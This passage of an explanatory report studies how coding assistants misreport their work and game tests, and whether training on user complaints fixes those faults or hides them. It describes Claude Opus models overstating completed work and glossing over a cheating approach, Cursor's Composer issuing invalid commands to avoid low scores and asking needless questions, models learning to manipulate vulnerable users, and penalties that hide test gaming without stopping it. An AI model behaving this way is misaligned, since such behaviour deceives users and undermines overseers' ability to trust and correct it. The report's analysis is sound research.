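The plain request thus missed about two fifths of the unfaithful claims, even though the model could search the whole record. In one report, the assistant claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, while the model given the plain request found no clear unfaithful claims in the summary.

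The tool's main advantage over a typical user is that it reads the record. A Claude Code user could give the saved transcript to a model and ask for the same check, but they would need to know that the transcript exists, have the original code or enough of it in the record, and be willing to run the check even when a report looks fine. The results for the plain request suggest that the wording of the instructions also matters, but the two methods differed in several ways, and the study can't isolate which difference was responsible.

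Users also have information that FaithDetector lacks. The researchers withheld everything that happened after the report, so the tool's input didn't show that a plugin hung when the user started it or that a page still showed only 100 results. The tool can flag a claim that goes beyond the evidence, but if the evidence is missing or ambiguous, someone may have to try the software to find out whether the claim is true. The test left out claims that the human annotators couldn't settle, so its scores don't cover these cases.

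The scores may be somewhat too high for other reasons. The researchers labelled the claims themselves, and they acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector. The recall figure also covers only claims they had identified in the reports, and they suggest searching the source material further to estimate what the detector misses.

### When the judge is wrong

FaithDetector's precision of 91 percent depends partly on how common the fault was in the test, where about one in five claims was unfaithful. If someone used it to look for a fault that occurs in 1 claim out of 100, and it made mistakes at the same rates, then among 10,000 claims it would catch 87 of the 100 bad ones but wrongly flag about 222 of the 9,900 good ones. Fewer than three in ten alarms would be right, and a person would have to check them all.

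Some false alarms occur because the judge is too strict. FaithDetector flagged the claim about the installation command mentioned earlier, which the annotators had accepted, because the assistant hadn't looked for the file afterwards. Model judges can also be too lenient. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that such judges sometimes rely on confident closing language when deciding whether an assistant has finished a task, so a judge used to check for false reassurance could miss it.

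Comparing forecasts with observed rates doesn't expose errors that the judge makes consistently. In the replay study, the same judge with the same instructions counted misbehaviour before and after release. If the judge consistently overlooked one type of false claim, both counts would omit it and the forecast would still look accurate. The judges of misalignment also depend on the model's reasoning, as OpenAI's earlier monitors did.

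OpenAI's figures show how much a measured rate can vary for a single model. OpenAI earlier put GPT-5.2's rate of deception in real traffic at 1.6 percent. In the replay study, the seven categories closest to deception together cover at most about 0.9 percent of the same model's responses. The two measurements used different traffic and different lists of behaviours, and the later one used refined definitions, so both figures could be right. But a change of this size between two reports could easily come from the measurement rather than the model.

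### Privacy and access

These methods require a person or an automated system to read conversations that users may consider private. OpenAI limited its replay study to users who had allowed the use of their data, removed identifying details automatically, and published only totals. The people and companies with the most sensitive work are therefore probably the least likely to be included.

Removing identifying details can also cause the judge to make mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts compared with GPT-5.4, and suggests that this step may have caused false positives. The card doesn't explain how, but the software might, for example, remove a name from the conversation and lead the judge to classify it as invented by the model.

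Only the developer has recent conversations from its own product, so outsiders can't repeat the main study. Williams and colleagues published their GPT-5.4 forecasts and scoring rules before they looked at the results, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. They filed the first forecasts before the model's release in March 2026, then improved the replay software and filed new ones in April. The table uses the April forecasts, which they made when the model was already in use but before they had seen the outcomes. They also disclosed and corrected two errors in their comparisons, both of which had favoured their method. Most figures from developers come with less disclosure than this, but OpenAI still holds the underlying conversations and labels.

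Outsiders can try similar replays with public data, but the estimates are less accurate. The researchers repeated the replays with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat replays correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Outside testers also usually can't see a model's reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance.

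WildChat contains ordinary chat, so these results may not carry over to coding assistants. SWE-chat would be the obvious substitute, and outsiders can already use it to compare work reports with transcripts. Replaying its sessions with a new model would be much harder, because the simulator in OpenAI's study had a copy of each project as it stood at the time, and the SWE-chat transcripts don't include these copies.

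## Does fixing what users complain about fix the rest?

Users complain about only some of an assistant's false reports and gamed tests, but many developers rely on those complaints. They release a model, watch how people use it and correct its faults in later versions, an approach often called iterative deployment. If the faults users notice have the same causes as the ones they miss, fixing the noticed ones could reduce both.

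### The case for correcting models after release

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, directly on what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, records how users respond to its work, and converts those responses into a reward. It then adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, runs its usual tests and releases the result.

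The Cursor team argues that simulated coding tasks can imitate a user's computer fairly well, but not the user. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". In their view, each attempted reward hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve training.

In a test with live users, this process improved Composer 1.5 slightly. The share of its edits that stayed in the project rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. The model also responded 10.3 percent faster, which may alone have pleased users.

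Cursor had earlier used the same approach for Tab, a feature that suggests the next few words or lines of code. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If that is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mostly stopped making the ones they would have rejected. Learning from users probably works best for a feature like Tab, because they can judge a short suggestion almost immediately.

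Developers also have a commercial reason to fix what annoys people. Ryan Greenblatt, who criticises current models at length in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), still expects the faults that are easiest to notice and measure to improve fairly quickly. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong who paid for both Claude and ChatGPT reported downgrading their Claude subscription mainly because of the behaviour Greenblatt describes.

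According to another commenter, a company that supplies Anthropic with training tasks said Anthropic had introduced rules against some of this behaviour at least a month before the essay. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 a few days after the essay, and the commenter found it less likely to solve only part of a problem. This is one person's account, but it suggests that Anthropic was already working on the fault.

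### Are disputes becoming less common?

The broadest evidence of improvement comes from Tang and colleagues, who fitted a straight line to the number of disputed episodes per user message between February 2025 and April 2026. The line falls by 0.000264 a day, or about 12 episodes per 100 messages over the period. That is a large drop, given average rates of 13.2 per 100 messages in code editors and 5.1 in the command line.

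Some of the drop may come from a shift from editor to command-line sessions, because command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months. If every session had been in an editor at the start and in the command line at the end, and the rate for each had stayed the same, the overall rate would still have fallen by 8.1 per 100 messages, about two thirds of the observed drop. The actual shift was smaller, so it probably doesn't account for all of the improvement.

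It's hard to say how much, though, because Tang and colleagues don't report this trend separately for editors and the command line. Disputes could also become rarer because users check less.

Inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of the disputes over the same period, while the shares of faulty code and wrong diagnoses fell. This doesn't mean that there were more false reports, or even more disputes about them. The difference between editors and the command line shows why:

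| | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed episodes per 100 user messages | 13.2 | 5.1 |
| Share involving inaccurate self-reporting | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Disputes over self-reporting per 100 messages (calculated) | about 2.7 | about 1.4 |

Self-reporting makes up a larger share of disputes in the command line, but users there dispute it about half as often per message. For the number of these disputes to stay constant over time, their share would have to grow enough to offset the fall in the total. If total disputes fell by half, for example, the share would have to double from 20 to 40 percent.

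The increase in share may be partly due to the move to the command line. The share also rose within editors alone and within the command line alone, but by too little to rule out chance. By contrast, violations of explicit instructions clearly grew as a share of disputes in both settings. Most likely, assistants have improved faster at coding than at following instructions, and perhaps than at reporting their work.

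### How fixes could leave hidden faults behind

The argument against relying on complaints goes like this:

1. Users complain about the faults they see.
2. Developers train their models against those complaints.
3. This training may remove a fault, or it may remove only the signs by which users recognised it.
4. The faults that remain are therefore harder to see.

Even if training removes every fault that users complain about, faults they never noticed can remain. This can happen without the model deliberately hiding anything.

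Suppose an assistant makes 100 serious faults in a month, and users can see 60 of them. The developer trains against complaints until only 10 visible faults remain. With these invented numbers, at least three outcomes are possible:

| What the training did | Visible faults | Hidden faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Removed a cause that both kinds shared | 10 | 7 | 17 |
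| Removed only visible faults | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Removed 20 visible faults and disguised 30 | 10 | 70 | 80 |

If users complain about the same share of visible faults throughout, complaints fall by five sixths in all three cases, so the developer can't tell from them whether it has removed 83 percent of the faults or 20 percent. Users are better off in every case, at least by this count, but in the last one they face many more faults they can't see.

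### What users can point to

Greenblatt's essay supports the idea that users see only some of the faults, but also shows how much a persistent user can find. He worked mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and found that they often exaggerated what they had done, stopped early or cheated without making this clear. He calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tends to make its work look successful, possibly at the expense of the work itself. He suspects that training rewarded work that looked good on tasks that were hard to grade, and doesn't think the behavior is usually a deliberate plan.

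In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a style of code that can be interrupted while it runs. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had converted the program, it replied that it hadn't.

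In another case, several copies of a model had tried different ways to raise a score, and Greenblatt asked a model to combine their work and describe the differences. One approach was plainly cheating. The model described it without a clear warning, and he wasted time on the combined version. When he asked about cheating, the model immediately identified that approach.

He caught these cases because he knew what he had asked for and questioned the model directly. Someone who accepted the first report would have had nothing specific to complain about. But the model's answers suggest that asking "did you complete the full instructions?" is an easy check that more users could try.

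Greenblatt warns that his use is unusual. He often gives models very hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and runs them for long periods in a system where one model assigns work to others. He expects these problems to be much rarer when a user works closely with the assistant on ordinary software. His experience can't be used to estimate how often typical Claude Code users encounter these problems, though it may be a better guide for people who leave an assistant to work alone.

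In the LessWrong discussion, the post recommending the essay spells out the commercial part of the argument, which is that companies mostly fix problems customers can clearly point to, and work that only looks successful is by nature hard to point to. The post also gives a counterargument. If a new model really did better work, customers might notice that their programs were more pleasant to use and easier to extend, even if they couldn't explain why, and they could reward the developer by staying.

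Another reply is that many results are hard to check only at first. Users eventually find out whether code works in production, and a developer could ask them again after six weeks. That would help with the special-cased `parse_date`, which fails when someone enters a new date, but much less with a skipped code review that never causes a bug.

### What developers do with complaints

A complaint inside a session doesn't by itself change the model. Tang and colleagues found that 51.9 percent of sessions had a disputed episode when an earlier session they followed in the same project also had one, compared with 33.6 percent of other sessions. Difficult projects and demanding users could explain the difference, but it shows that problems often recur after a user has objected.

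Developers who act on complaints don't always retrain the model. In spring 2026, Anthropic responded to complaints about Claude Code by changing a setting, fixing a bug and withdrawing an instruction. Reversing a bad setting is unlikely to teach a model to disguise its faults, so the argument applies mainly to cases where users' reactions affect training.

Developers may also fail to train away a conspicuous fault. In replies to commenters, Greenblatt says he had expected companies not to release models that obviously reward hack, because he thought the problem would be easy to fix. He now says he was wrong.

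### When approval becomes the reward

An April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows both the danger of training on user approval and the value of complaints. According to OpenAI, one of several changes to GPT-4o in the update was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before the full release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but the company went ahead because the results from users were positive. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* (2025) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the changes together had weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

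Many users then complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The company explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. People had liked individual answers, or at least hadn't objected to them, but disliked the model after using it for longer.

The case involved chat, so it can't show how user ratings affect fabricated test runs. Flattery also appears in the answer itself, where any user can see it, and the complaints came quickly. A coding assistant could likewise learn from a mistaken thumbs-up for "All tests pass", but the user won't withdraw that rating unless they find the fault.

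In an earlier experiment, Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users in ways that earned good ratings. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

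This makes the fault hard to find by sampling. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 36 percent chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Most real users could also truthfully say that the model had treated them well.

A comparable coding assistant would write honest reports for developers who inspect its changes and careless ones for those who don't. There seems to be no published evidence that a released assistant does this. The experiment used simulated users and made their feedback the target of training, whereas AI companies usually combine several rewards. It shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how likely it is in a coding product.

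### What Composer learned from real users

Cursor's account is more directly relevant because it concerns a coding model and real users. Jackson and colleagues report two reward hacks that appeared during training.

Composer issues commands, for example to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid command. The model learned to issue an invalid command when it was likely to fail a task, because it would then avoid a bad score. Cursor solved this by counting invalid commands as failures.

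The other hack was harder to recognise. Part of the reward came from the model's edits, and Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, so this behaviour might look sensible in a single conversation. Cursor discovered the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. The company says the rate of edits would otherwise have dropped steeply.

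These examples partly support Cursor's claim that reward hacks become bug reports. The company found the hacks and fixed the training. But a user who gets a polite question before a risky change has little reason to complain, even if the question is unnecessary. Cursor learned about the unnecessary questions by looking at the model's behaviour across many sessions, which individual users can't do.

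Cursor's argument also depends on its own stated condition that the reward "truly captures what users want". If it does, a higher reward means a better model. Suppose Composer writes the special-cased `parse_date`, and the user sees three passing tests, keeps the code and doesn't complain. This looks exactly like an honest solution if the only measures are whether the edit stays in the project and whether the user is dissatisfied. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, so if the function fails two weeks later, the training may never connect that failure with the edit.

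The small gains from the live test are ambiguous in the same way. Users may have kept more edits because the code was better, or because they found fewer reasons to question it. Cursor published no count of false reports or gamed tests before and after the training, so readers can't tell from these figures whether either became less common. Live training may be unrelated to the later gap between Composer 2.5's normal and strict benchmark scores, but a company that learns from real users can evidently still release a model that appears to game tests.

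Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as assistants take on longer jobs, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That could help when the result visibly fails, but each judgement could also cover more work that the user hasn't seen.

### Does training remove a fault or its signs?

When OpenAI penalized a model's written reasoning, the penalties hid its test gaming without stopping it. Wen and colleagues trained a model with a reward that made its incorrect programs harder for students to reject. Neither team trained on complaints from users of a released assistant, but both experiments show that a model can learn to pass a check and still have the fault the check was meant to catch.

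By contrast, the Qwen Team's changes to training reduced hacking and increased clean solutions. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to admit failure, was less deceptive than o3 in ordinary conversations too. Both developers searched for the behaviour themselves, using tests and transcripts, so they could train against faults that no user had reported. These results therefore support monitoring more than relying on complaints.

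Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 left large tasks badly unfinished less often than Opus 4.5. He attributes most of this to its ability to take in more text at once, which let it work much longer before reaching the point where it tended to give up. The underlying tendency to give up seemed only moderately better. He also saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6, but he had started giving it tasks that made cheating more likely, so the two models aren't directly comparable.

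No published study seems to have trained a coding assistant on user complaints and then measured both its visible and its hidden faults. Such a study would test the most important step in the argument. It's reasonable to believe that training on complaints can disguise faults in coding assistants, but nobody has shown how often it does.

### The faults that remain

If developers fix the faults that users see, the remaining faults will on average be harder for users to see, even if training doesn't disguise any of them. They won't necessarily be hard for everyone to see. In a reply to Greenblatt, an employee of an AI company argues that the behaviour Greenblatt describes comes from learned habits and is easier to detect and measure than a deliberate effort to deceive. In the employee's experience, current models also generally admit their mistakes when asked, and Greenblatt largely agrees.

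He is less optimistic about relying on another model to find the problems. He added checklists and separate reviewing models to his own system, and estimates that measures like these solved about 80 percent of one aspect of the problem and 50 percent of another. The reviewing models sometimes accepted misleading reports from the models they were checking. They did better when he told them which kind of cheating to look for, but that requires someone to have already thought of it.

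Greenblatt thinks there is a roughly 70 percent chance that the exact behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models. He gives about a 45 percent chance that it almost disappears. These predictions are for work that is as hard for future models as his current tasks are for today's. But he thinks similar faults are very likely to persist where even experts disagree about whether the work is good.

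He also worries about training on real use, which companies may adopt to reduce sloppy or misleading work and which would let them train on the tasks they care about. If the model scores well whenever nobody catches a shortcut, it could learn to factor in whether a shortcut will be caught, over longer and longer periods. This is a prediction about more capable models. Composer's broken commands show that a model can learn to avoid a bad score in live training, but not that it plans to escape discovery weeks later.

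Wei Dai, another commenter, suggests that a problem may remain even if developers stop models from trying to look successful. The models may make an honest effort and still produce wrong answers that look right to both people and themselves. Dai is writing about AI safety research, but something similar can happen when a coding assistant misreads a requirement and builds the same mistake into both its code and its test. Training the assistant to report its work honestly wouldn't correct that, because its report would already match what it knew.
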